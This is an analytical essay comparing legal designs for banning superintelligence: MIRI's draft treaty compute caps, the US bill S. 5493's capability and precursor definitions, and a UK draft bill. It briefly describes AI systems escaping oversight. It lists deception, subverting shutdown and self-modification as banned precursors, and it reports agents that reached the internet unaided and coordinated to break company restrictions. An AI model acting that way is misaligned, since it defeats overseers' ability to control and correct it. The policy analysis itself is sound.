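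The numerical limits support a much vaguer prohibition. The parties promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No developer could check a project against that definition. But the draft adds that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence, and it provides no way to rebut this presumption. A government that accuses another of breaking the treaty would need to prove only how much training took place, not what the developer intended or what the model could do.

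For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the scheme is closer to licensing. The developer must give the treaty's technical body its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be physically present and approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The developer may use only techniques from an official whitelist. The technical body can also pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

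The whitelist is a rule, since a developer can read it in advance. The power to pause a run is a standard. The inspectors' power to refuse a run is in effect a standard too, because the draft doesn't list all the grounds for refusal. A developer can tell from the 10^22 threshold whether it must ask for permission, but not whether it will get it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was somewhat more predictable. It treated 30 days of silence from the agency as approval, although the agency could extend the deadline.

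The two versions also differ on who must approve a lasting change to the thresholds. In both, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council had 15 members and could decide by majority in the earlier version, while in the November 2025 version its initial members are the United States and China, and both must agree. Scher and colleagues say this requirement protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. It also lets either country block a permanent reduction, which could be a serious weakness if the compute needed to build a dangerous system keeps falling.

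### Why the limit is so low

According to MIRI, a training run of 10^24 operations would cost about a million dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model, and about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025. MIRI's team did not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it set the limit well below the compute used to train them, mainly because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take.

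Existing forecasting methods do not solve this problem. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which relate the compute used in training to a model's average error at predicting text. A company can use several small training runs to estimate the error of a much larger one. But nobody knows what level of error corresponds to an ability such as doing AI research without human help. The laws also assume that algorithms and the quality of data stay the same, while both keep improving. MIRI thinks that forecasts might become reliable if a treaty halted that improvement. The compute limit would then be a better guide to a model's abilities in later years than on the day it came into force.

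The team calls its choice a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 operations are too few to build a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that no illicit research will make 10^22 enough. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. The team also expected models trained with 10^24 operations to become more capable during the one or two years before any treaty came into force. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement keeps the same thresholds.

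The case for a precise limit does not settle what the number should be, and supporters of a limit disagree widely. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 operations on the total compute behind any model's output, and a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second when the model runs. His cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because he intends it for a narrower purpose. He describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and accepts that only a very low cap would be likely to prevent dangerous AGI. Keep the Future Human therefore relies on legal liability and licensing for AGI, and uses the cap as a backstop against a runaway to superintelligence.

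### Finding the chips

Governments can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. Each country would also send the technical body a register of these chips, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce those processors.

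Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the facility would have to switch them off.

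The 16-chip limit is meant to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity in a fast 8-bit format would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, the main limit. The earlier estimates of two weeks and four years assumed a slower format. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range fairly easily, but would take impractically long to break the main limit.

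Larger hidden clusters are a greater problem. The authors think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the same assumed speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and 100 would take less than four months. A country could therefore break the main limit with a cluster that its rivals might not find.

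A higher cap would be easier to verify, because a run of 10^26 operations needs far more hardware. MIRI acknowledges this, and that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, but gives the point little weight. Its lower cap makes the treaty safer if everyone complies, but also easier to break in secret. MIRI tries to compensate by including whistleblower protection and inspections of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice in the draft.

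### Research without a number

The draft also restricts research, so that better algorithms do not undo the cap on compute. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", and they could not find a numerical limit for them. The restrictions cover research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification, but the draft permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

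Some of the categories under this heading are fairly close to rules. One covers the design of more powerful or more efficient AI chips, and an engineer can usually tell whether a new chip does more work per unit of electricity than the last one. Another covers improvements to general training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. The draft sets no threshold for a significant increase. It also requires countries to set up secure ways for researchers to report inadvertent discoveries.

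The authors' solution is a research division within the technical body, which would sort restricted work into "controlled" research, which it monitors, and "banned" research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Researchers could ask the division which category their work belonged to before starting it. A published answer would turn part of the standard into a rule, as Kaplow defines the terms. The authors compare the arrangement with American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and officials decide what to release.

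But these answers would be rules only for people who had asked or whose projects closely resembled an earlier case. The division could also change the categories. A university lecturer with a new idea for training models more efficiently would have to describe it to officials to find out whether she could teach it.

Verification would also be harder, because inspectors would have to monitor people instead of machines. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly track that many people, but they would struggle to track the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences. A handful of researchers working on a new approach with ordinary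 computers might escape notice. The treaty's precise limit on training therefore depends on a second prohibition that is vague and difficult to verify.

### Agreements between states that share no court

Within a country, a vague law can work because a court decides what it means and both sides have to accept the decision. The United States and China have no such court. If a treaty banned only "dangerous AI development", the two governments might sincerely disagree about whether a Chinese project was dangerous, and nobody would have the authority to settle the matter. Under a limit of 10^24 training operations, they could still disagree about the facts, but they would be arguing about the same quantity. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for numerical caps, which they say prevent disputes over what words mean.

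Under the draft's dispute procedure, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can take the case to the executive council. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against itself or an inspection of its own territory. The draft therefore expects both countries to use their intelligence agencies to check on each other, and gives both all of the technical body's data.

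Each government would in practice decide for itself whether the other had broken the treaty, and the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, against a project aimed at superintelligence. Under the presumption about intent, evidence of training above the limit would count as evidence of that aim. The limit shows each government more clearly what to avoid and makes it harder for a rival to justify an attack on mere suspicion. Governments would still have to use judgement, since any attack must also be "necessary and proportionate".

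Arms control provides several precedents for numerical limits. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons. A limit can also be set below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, uses past arms control agreements as models for a treaty on AI.

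The 150-kiloton limit did not prevent disputes, however. During the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, while some seismologists thought that officials were overestimating the size of the Soviet explosions. The limit was clear, but they disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's yield from a tremor recorded far away. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better methods of verification. Governments could have similar arguments about a training run if their only evidence was the electricity use of a distant building. A single training run over the danger line might also do irreparable harm, which a nuclear test slightly over the limit did not.

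In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the most successful nuclear treaty, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", with no minimum weight or yield. The International Atomic Energy Agency plans inspections using the amounts of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. Hernandez mentions these amounts when she says that nuclear treaties ban precise quantities, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid countries to hold them for peaceful purposes. Her figures of 500 kg and 300 km for missiles come from voluntary export guidelines. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for banning a technology in advance, defines the weapons by what their makers designed them to do.

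The record therefore does not show that a ban needs a numerical limit to hold. Governments did not need a number to define nuclear weapons because they already agreed on what one was, and they used numbers to help inspectors detect one being built. They have no such agreement about superintelligence, since nobody has seen one. This makes a number more useful for AI than it was for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also makes the number harder to choose than it was for the designers of nuclear safeguards, who knew roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires.

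The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Governments negotiating over AI might likewise drop the MIRI draft's restrictions on research and keep its limit on training, even though the limit depends on those restrictions.

Scher and colleagues say that the earlier treaties they cite as precedents show that such measures are politically and practically possible, but not that they would work for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is widely considered a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would not be considered a success if it had even one such failure.

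### Harmless large models

An obvious objection to a cap of 10^24 operations is that it would forbid many harmless models. A system that only forecasts the weather would be illegal if its training passed the limit, although it could not overpower anyone. The team acknowledges that the cap would also prohibit new general-purpose models no larger than ones that were already in wide use without causing a catastrophe. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". The cap also faces a political objection. Hernandez thinks that governments are unlikely to halt all frontier development and will dismiss a ban that leaves no room for beneficial progress.

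The team replies partly that people could legally keep using every model that existed before the treaty, however large, and could modify each one with up to 10^23 operations of further training. The technical body could also exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above the main limit. It would test new models within the permitted range and could propose a different threshold if the results justified one.

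The rest of the reply is that a cap set too low does less harm than one set too high. If the cap is too low, the world goes without some useful models until governments raise it, whereas a cap that is too high may lead to a catastrophe that leaves no chance to correct it. This is a good reason to leave a wide margin, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. Nobody can prove that 10^24 operations are safe either, so the same reasoning would support a cap of 10^23 or 10^22. The team stops at 10^24 because models trained with that many operations have not seemed dangerous, but in 2025 it could have said the same about models trained with ten times as many. The gap between the two figures is mostly an allowance for better training methods, and the size of that allowance is a guess.

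The exemptions reduce the loss but make the rule less precise. A developer who wants to train a large medical model has to persuade the head of the technical body that it is safe, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. Officials would have to predict what a model could do before anyone had trained it, which the numerical limit was supposed to make unnecessary. This should be manageable for a system trained only on weather records or medical scans, but much harder for a general-purpose model that a company describes as a medical assistant.

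## The case for a ban defined by what a system could do

An official who exempts a medical model from a compute cap has to predict what the model will be able to do. Supporters of a capability definition think the law should judge every system by what it could do, because that is what matters. A compute cap can forbid a harmless weather model and still allow a small model that can design a pathogen. Lowering the cap catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. A law that forbids the dangerous ability avoids this trade-off, at least in theory, because it applies regardless of how much training a system needed or what method its developer used.

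AI companies have made promises in similar terms, several of which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay the release of new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made comparable promises in 2025. As quoted, each promise depends on whether the company can keep its systems safe, and none gives a figure for training compute. The sponsors complain that the companies have taken no meaningful steps to back them up. Under a capability ban, someone other than the company would decide when it had to stop.

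### The definition in S. 5493

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (Ganglani, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). The Senate bill is S. 5493. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the Act as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

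The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to the paraphrase in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), one definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system that meets either definition would be illegal, so a narrow system could count as a superintelligence. Ganglani suggests that a model able to design a pathogen would arguably qualify. That is debatable, because a model that only designs the pathogen would leave the destruction to someone else.

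The introduced bill's performance definition is narrower than the one in the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, so a system that only matched a good accountant, programmer and lawyer might have qualified. The bill requires a system to be better than people at most tasks. Its danger definition is slightly wider than the summary's, which mentioned only the "disempowerment" of humanity, with the overthrow of the U.S. government as an example. The bill adds humanity's destruction.

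Both definitions are standards. "Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field, and somebody would have to decide which tasks to count. The danger definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can let a system try to disempower humanity to see whether it succeeds. Evaluators could give it smaller tasks in a simulation, such as breaking into a copy of a bank's network, and extrapolate from the results. Whether a system met that definition would also depend on the rest of the world. The same system might be able to shut down every power grid this year but not next year, if engineers had repaired the flaws it relied on.

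The MIRI draft treaty and S. 5493 define superintelligence very similarly, but the treaty lets a government prove a breach by counting operations, while S. 5493 relies on a list of warning signs.

### Precursor characteristics

The bill calls these warning signs "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason reports that the bill defines them as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and then lists six. Two are the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sponsors' press release of 3 September also mentions subverting shutdown commands, which is probably the sixth.

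The introduced bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits, and it counts use inside the developer's own company as deployment. This is a large change from the one-page summary, which has no list of precursors and has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The summary's approach would presumably have let a developer whose model turned out to be good at hacking remove that ability and carry on, but under the bill the developer would already be in violation for developing or possessing the model.

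The ban on possession could be especially far-reaching. It could apply to a company that trained its model years earlier, and perhaps to anyone who has downloaded a copy. An owner who has done nothing new could also violate the ban if other people discover that the model has an ability its developer never noticed. This cannot happen under a compute cap, because the number of operations used to train a model stays the same however people later use it.

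Some of the traits are easier to test for than superintelligence. A company can put a model on an isolated network and see whether it breaks into the other machines. "Deceiving humans" is much less definite, since it covers a model that bluffs well at poker. A ban on systems that modify their own functions could also cover ordinary engineering. Ganglani points out that software that automatically searches for better training settings is a weak form of self-improvement.

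The phrase "greatly accelerate" is also a standard. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR calculated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason notes that people could debate whether a doubling is "great" enough, but suggests that "automate" leaves less room for argument.

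"Automate" may be less clear than that. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, and automating the whole process of research, and argues that none of these guarantees the next. The bill refers to automating the "process" of AI research, which a court might take to mean that AI does all of the research or only that it does many of the tasks. Under the second reading, the bill would cover models already in use, as its critics say.

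Narayanan himself suggests regulating closed loops in which AI systems build their own successors. He thinks people keep control as long as they have enough points at which to oversee the process, and that they could lose it in such a loop. He considers these loops more important and more tractable to regulate than compute, superintelligence or levels of harm. Casar has said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI, should be a priority in the next Congress. According to Reason, S. 5493 uses that term once and does not define it. A ban on closed loops would be easier to enforce than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can ask who approved each step. The law would still have to say how much human involvement is enough, or a company could comply with only token involvement.

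The phrase "could lead to" is the vaguest part of the bill. Almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence, including better memory or a cheaper way of running existing models. The phrase matters little if the six traits are a complete list, but if they are only examples, a court could add a seventh after somebody had built a system with that trait.

### Penalties and the new department

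Under S. 5493, individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A court could also order a company to dissolve, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". Ganglani notes that fines under the EU's AI Act stop at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The bill avoids two of the weaknesses that Hernandez expected in a ban on AGI, because it does not rely on fines and it covers systems that companies build and use internally.

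Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who meant to obey the law could still be guilty of taking an unreasonable risk. The main evidence would probably be the company's own forecasts and test results. This gives companies an incentive not to study the dangers of their models carefully, because doing so creates documents that a prosecutor would use against them.

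A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, with advice from a board of experts. According to Roll Call, the department would set rules for AI development, and companies would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Any company building or selling advanced AI would also need a charter from the department, according to Stan.

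The bill also contains a rule that would immediately stop work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more. Stan reports that this pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The sponsors use a compute threshold for the temporary measure and a capability definition for the permanent one.

### Who would decide what the words mean

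In an American criminal trial, the judge tells the jury what the statute means and the jury decides whether the facts fit. The department could narrow the meaning of many of the phrases before any trial by publishing tests or by approving some projects and refusing others. The table shows who would probably have the most influence over each provision.

| Provision | Form | Who would give it content |
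|---|---|---|
| Pause on training with 10^25 operations or more | Rule | Congress |
| Better than humans at most tasks | Standard | The department, then a judge and jury |
| Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Standard | The department, then a judge and jury |
| "Could lead to" superintelligence | Standard | A judge |
| "Greatly accelerate" AI research | Standard | The department, then a jury |
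| Recklessness | Standard | A jury |
| Department fully staffed, with clear rules | Standard | The department, unless somebody sues |

The department's interpretation might not be final. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide what an ambiguous statute means without deferring to an agency's reading. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term, within limits. If the drafters want a published test for "most domains or tasks" to bind the courts, they should explicitly give the department that power. Otherwise a judge might reject the test after a company has passed it.

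Jurors are an odd choice for deciding whether a system could overpower humanity. They decide difficult technical questions in other trials, such as whether a drug caused an illness, after hearing experts from both sides, but those experts can usually examine something that has already happened. In a trial under S. 5493, experts would often be arguing about what a system would do if somebody let it.

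### Deciding too late

The main objection to a standard in this field is that a court settles its meaning only after people act. If the act is building a machine that can overpower the government, the ruling comes too late to be useful.

Faster courts would not solve this, because the offence of developing a superintelligence is not complete until one exists, and a prosecutor who filed charges that same day would already be late. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, reports that supporters of a ban believe even limited experiments with such a system could have irreversible results. If they are right, the law most needs to prevent the first violation, for which there is no precedent.

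Rapid progress makes the objection stronger. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. It cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Prosecuting a large company can easily take several years. Regulators might also learn of a violation late. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had reached the internet on their own and were coordinating to break the company's restrictions.

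Some supporters of a ban make much the same point about delay. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with two arguments. The first is that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. The second is that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The second argument weakens the first, because courts can rely on experts to say whether a building was unsafe when they can wait until it has been built, and often until it has collapsed.

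An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would delay the decision even longer. According to the text on congress.wiki, it would set up a programme to test AI systems and require officials to propose options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill would forbid developers to deploy advanced systems without complying with the testing programme, but it would not forbid superintelligence. Congress would receive a detailed recommendation within 360 days of enactment and would then have to pass another law to impose a ban. The testing could help lawmakers write a better definition, but only if they had time to use the results.

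### Punishing the steps before superintelligence

Defenders of a capability definition can answer that the law can apply before a system is finished. The summary of 3 September extends the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. In American criminal law, an attempt usually requires that someone intended to commit the crime and took a "substantial step" towards it. A company that had written a plan for building superintelligence, bought the chips and started training might have done enough to be convicted, even if the model would never have worked.

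This reply is limited because an attempt, in the usual legal sense, requires intent. A company that wants only a very good research assistant, but knows there is a serious risk that the model will turn out to be much more powerful, is reckless but is not attempting to build a superintelligence. A law against attempts works best against developers who have announced that superintelligence is their goal, and those developers could stop announcing it on legal advice.

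The precursor offences fill much of this gap, because they apply whatever the developer hopes to build. The Controlled Substances Act similarly regulates named chemicals used to make illegal drugs, so the police can intervene before anyone has made the drug. But a chemist can identify pseudoephedrine with a routine test, and the Act makes possessing it a crime only if the owner intends to make drugs or has reasonable cause to believe that somebody will. S. 5493 has a vaguer list of precursors and no exception for people with harmless aims.

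A vague precursor offence is still less vulnerable to the objection about timing than a vague offence of building superintelligence. Suppose prosecutors charge a company whose model does a quarter of its research work, and a court holds that this counts as automation. The company had only a standard to guide it when it acted, but the decision comes before anybody has built a superintelligence. Other developers then have something close to a rule, because the decision gives them an approximate numerical limit on how much research they can hand over to AI. The courts and prisons would also still be working, so the penalties could deter people in the ordinary way.

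Precedent can do this only if courts keep up with the technology. At the pace Anthropic reported in 2026, if a court took two years to rule on a model, developers would have replaced it long before the ruling. The department could react faster by publishing its own limit, but that limit would be a rule.

### Approval in advance

Licensing addresses the timing problem more directly, because an official applies the standard before the developer acts. Drug regulation in the United States works this way. The law requires a new drug to be safe and effective, which is a standard, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a particular drug meets it before the company can sell it. The FDA has published enough guidance on trials and evidence that companies can predict much of what it will accept.

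The requirement to submit plans before development is a more important safeguard than approval before public release, provided that the department can reject the plans. The FDA can safely wait until a company wants to test a drug on people, because a drug in a laboratory freezer harms nobody. But a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as its developer runs it, long before the company offers it to customers. Approval before public release, the stage that Roll Call and Fortune describe, would then come too late.

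At that stage the department would have no system to test. It could look at the planned amount of compute, the abilities of the company's previous model, and the results of smaller trial runs. These are all proxies, which supporters of a capability definition wanted to avoid. An official who refuses every plan above a certain size is applying a compute cap, even if the statute defines the ban by capability.

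The department would still have more freedom than it would under a law that set one number. It could consider several kinds of evidence together, and refuse a small project with an alarming new method while approving a large weather model. But companies would want to know how it weighed the evidence, and the department would probably publish guidelines to avoid answering the same questions repeatedly. Developers could read them before acting, which would make the standard more like a rule.

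### Court orders

A court can also intervene early by ordering a company to stop. To get a preliminary injunction from a federal court, the government generally has to show that it is likely to win the case and that irreparable harm is likely without the order. The court also weighs the burden on each side and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. A risk to humanity's survival would meet the irreparable harm requirement if the judge believed the risk was real.

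An injunction turns a standard into a precise command for one company. Federal procedure requires the order to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so a judge could not tell a company only to avoid building superintelligence. The judge would have to forbid something specific, such as resuming the training of a particular model. The company's competitors might learn very little from such an order.

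Somebody has to know about a project before asking a court to stop it, so an injunction depends on the advance plans, inspectors or whistleblowers. American courts are also traditionally reluctant to use injunctions to prevent crimes unless a statute authorises it, so a bill that relied on this remedy would need to grant the power clearly. Even then, the judge would have to predict what a half-trained model would become, often within days and with the company's experts denying any danger. In a close case, the evidence would again be the amount of training planned and the abilities of earlier models.

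Court orders, licensing and precursor offences all let the government act sooner, but they also make a capability definition work more like a numerical limit. Officials who decide earlier can learn less from the system itself and have to rely more on indirect measures set in advance. The capability definition still establishes what those measures are for, and it lets officials act against a system that is plainly dangerous even though it passes every published test.

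### Deciding when a ban can end

Someone also has to decide when the conditions for lifting a ban have been met. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* names nobody to judge whether there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety or "strong public buy-in".

Courts have some experience with judging scientific consensus. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court rejected evidence from an early lie detector because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Judges applied this test for decades and often disagreed about which field counted. A technique can look generally accepted among the people who use it for a living but controversial when other scientists are included. The same question would arise over superintelligence. Researchers at the leading AI companies know the systems best, but many would profit from lifting the ban. A poll of all computer scientists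 would include many people who have never worked on AI safety.

Public buy-in is easier to measure but has no obvious threshold. Poll results can change with the wording of the question, and the United States has no national referendum. If Congress decided, a vote in favour might itself count as buy-in, although legislators could vote for something most of their constituents opposed. Sanders's separate bill on data centres has a similarly open condition. It would stop construction until Congress passed legislation that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Because the bill also requires Congress to end the moratorium expressly, Congress would decide whether its own legislation was good enough.

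Naming who can lift the ban matters more than precisely defining the condition for lifting it. If only a particular body can lift the ban, a vague condition does little harm, because the ban stays in force until that body acts. A mistaken refusal delays the benefits of superintelligence, but the body can reverse it later. If the law names nobody, a developer could announce that scientists had reached the required consensus, build the system, and defend that claim in court afterwards. The vague condition would then have the same fault as a vague prohibition, since the court would settle its meaning only after the developer had acted.

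S. 5493 avoids the problem for its permanent ban by including no conditions. To lift the ban, Congress would have to repeal or amend the law, and the procedure for doing so is clear. But Congress could do this without scientific consensus if enough members were worried about losing a race with China. Campaigners could argue that the Statement's two conditions had not been met, but they could not ask a court to enforce them.

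The bill's temporary pause does depend on a standard, because it ends when the department is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. The department would presumably announce when it had met these conditions, and a company or campaign group that disagreed might sue. An administration that wanted to end the pause quickly could hire enough people and publish a short set of rules. An administration that left the department's posts empty would keep the pause in force, even if it did so because it disliked the scheme.

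## The case for a broad ban with detailed rules beneath it

A ban can also combine a standard with rules. The standard sets out what the law is for, and officials write rules under it that specify what people must do. British road traffic law works this way. It has numerical speed limits and an offence of careless driving, so a driver who stays under the limit in thick fog can still be guilty. On most days she can tell from the limit how fast she may drive, and the offence covers conditions that nobody had in mind when they set the limit.

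Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence through a broad standard with detailed rules beneath it. The rules would give developers guidance, and the standard would still apply to dangerous systems that the rules missed. In the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and creating a regulatory regime to monitor developers and enforce the ban. The bill he introduced nine months later is meant to do both.

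### The UK bill and the government's response

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It finished a draft in May 2026 and released the bill on 7 September, MLex reported in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel introduced it the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law.

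The September definition of superintelligence, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes, matches the May draft except that "capabilities" has become "capability". This should make no legal difference, because the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes. The law firm's summary of the offences, the controls on precursors and the duty to seek a global ban also matches the draft. The clause numbers and wording below come from the May draft.

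The government opposed the bill from the start. Ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On 12 October, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) announced the narrower measures, which were stronger cyber defences for government, a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and a review of how a separate cyber security bill could better protect essential services.

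Parliament had scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. It apparently did not take place, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, so this one has little chance.

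On 30 November Burnham urged countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He had just received a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham's principle is a standard with no rules beneath it. If ministers tried to turn it into law, they would face most of the drafting problems in Sobel's bill.

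### The definition and the three kinds of precursor

Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could do serious harm to national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). To apply this definition, a court would have to predict who would win a conflict that had not happened. It would not have to decide which cognitive tasks to count, which S. 5493 would require, because the definition does not mention human performance.

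Some verbs in the list are much weaker than others. A program that commits fraud without getting caught has circumvented the police, although it could not neutralise them. It would fall outside the definition only because it does not seriously damage national security. Sobel's earlier amendment, which would have given ministers the power to shut down data centres as a last resort, used a different definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that definition as covering systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". A system had to be able to do all three, which is harder to prove than what the new definition requires.

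Clauses 4 to 6 divide the precursors of superintelligence into resources, skills and "accelerants", meaning research goals that would make it much easier to build.

| Kind of precursor | What ministers must list | What the draft does |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Compute | Makes large suppliers record and report who uses it |
| Skill | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Makes developers take precautions against improving it |
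| Accelerant | Automated AI research and development | Forbids it |

The draft uses "compute" to mean the capacity of AI chips, not the number of operations in a training run, and it sets no limit on how much anyone may use. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, who would have to keep a register of their customers. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. Officials would use information about chips to find projects they should examine more closely.

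Under the draft, a model has a precursor skill only if it can use that skill "independently", with no more than nominal human involvement. A model that breaks into a network after a person presses a button would count, but one that helps a human hacker write code would not. The draft also specifies how much human involvement keeps automated research legal, which a ban on closed loops alone would leave unclear. Research is banned if AI systems determine or materially influence its aims or methods and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A court would have to decide what counts as a stage. The research rule, unlike the skills rule, does not discount nominal involvement, so a manager might satisfy it by signing off plans she had barely read.

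### Offences and regulations

Clause 7 creates two versions of the main offence. A person commits the intentional version by deliberately doing something designed to develop a superintelligence or to facilitate its development. The reckless version covers activities done with reckless disregard for the risk that they will do either. Facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. On this wording, a company that trains a model to hack better commits the intentional offence even if it has no interest in superintelligence. It is no defence that the company intended the work to be beneficial or that it followed a voluntary safety code.

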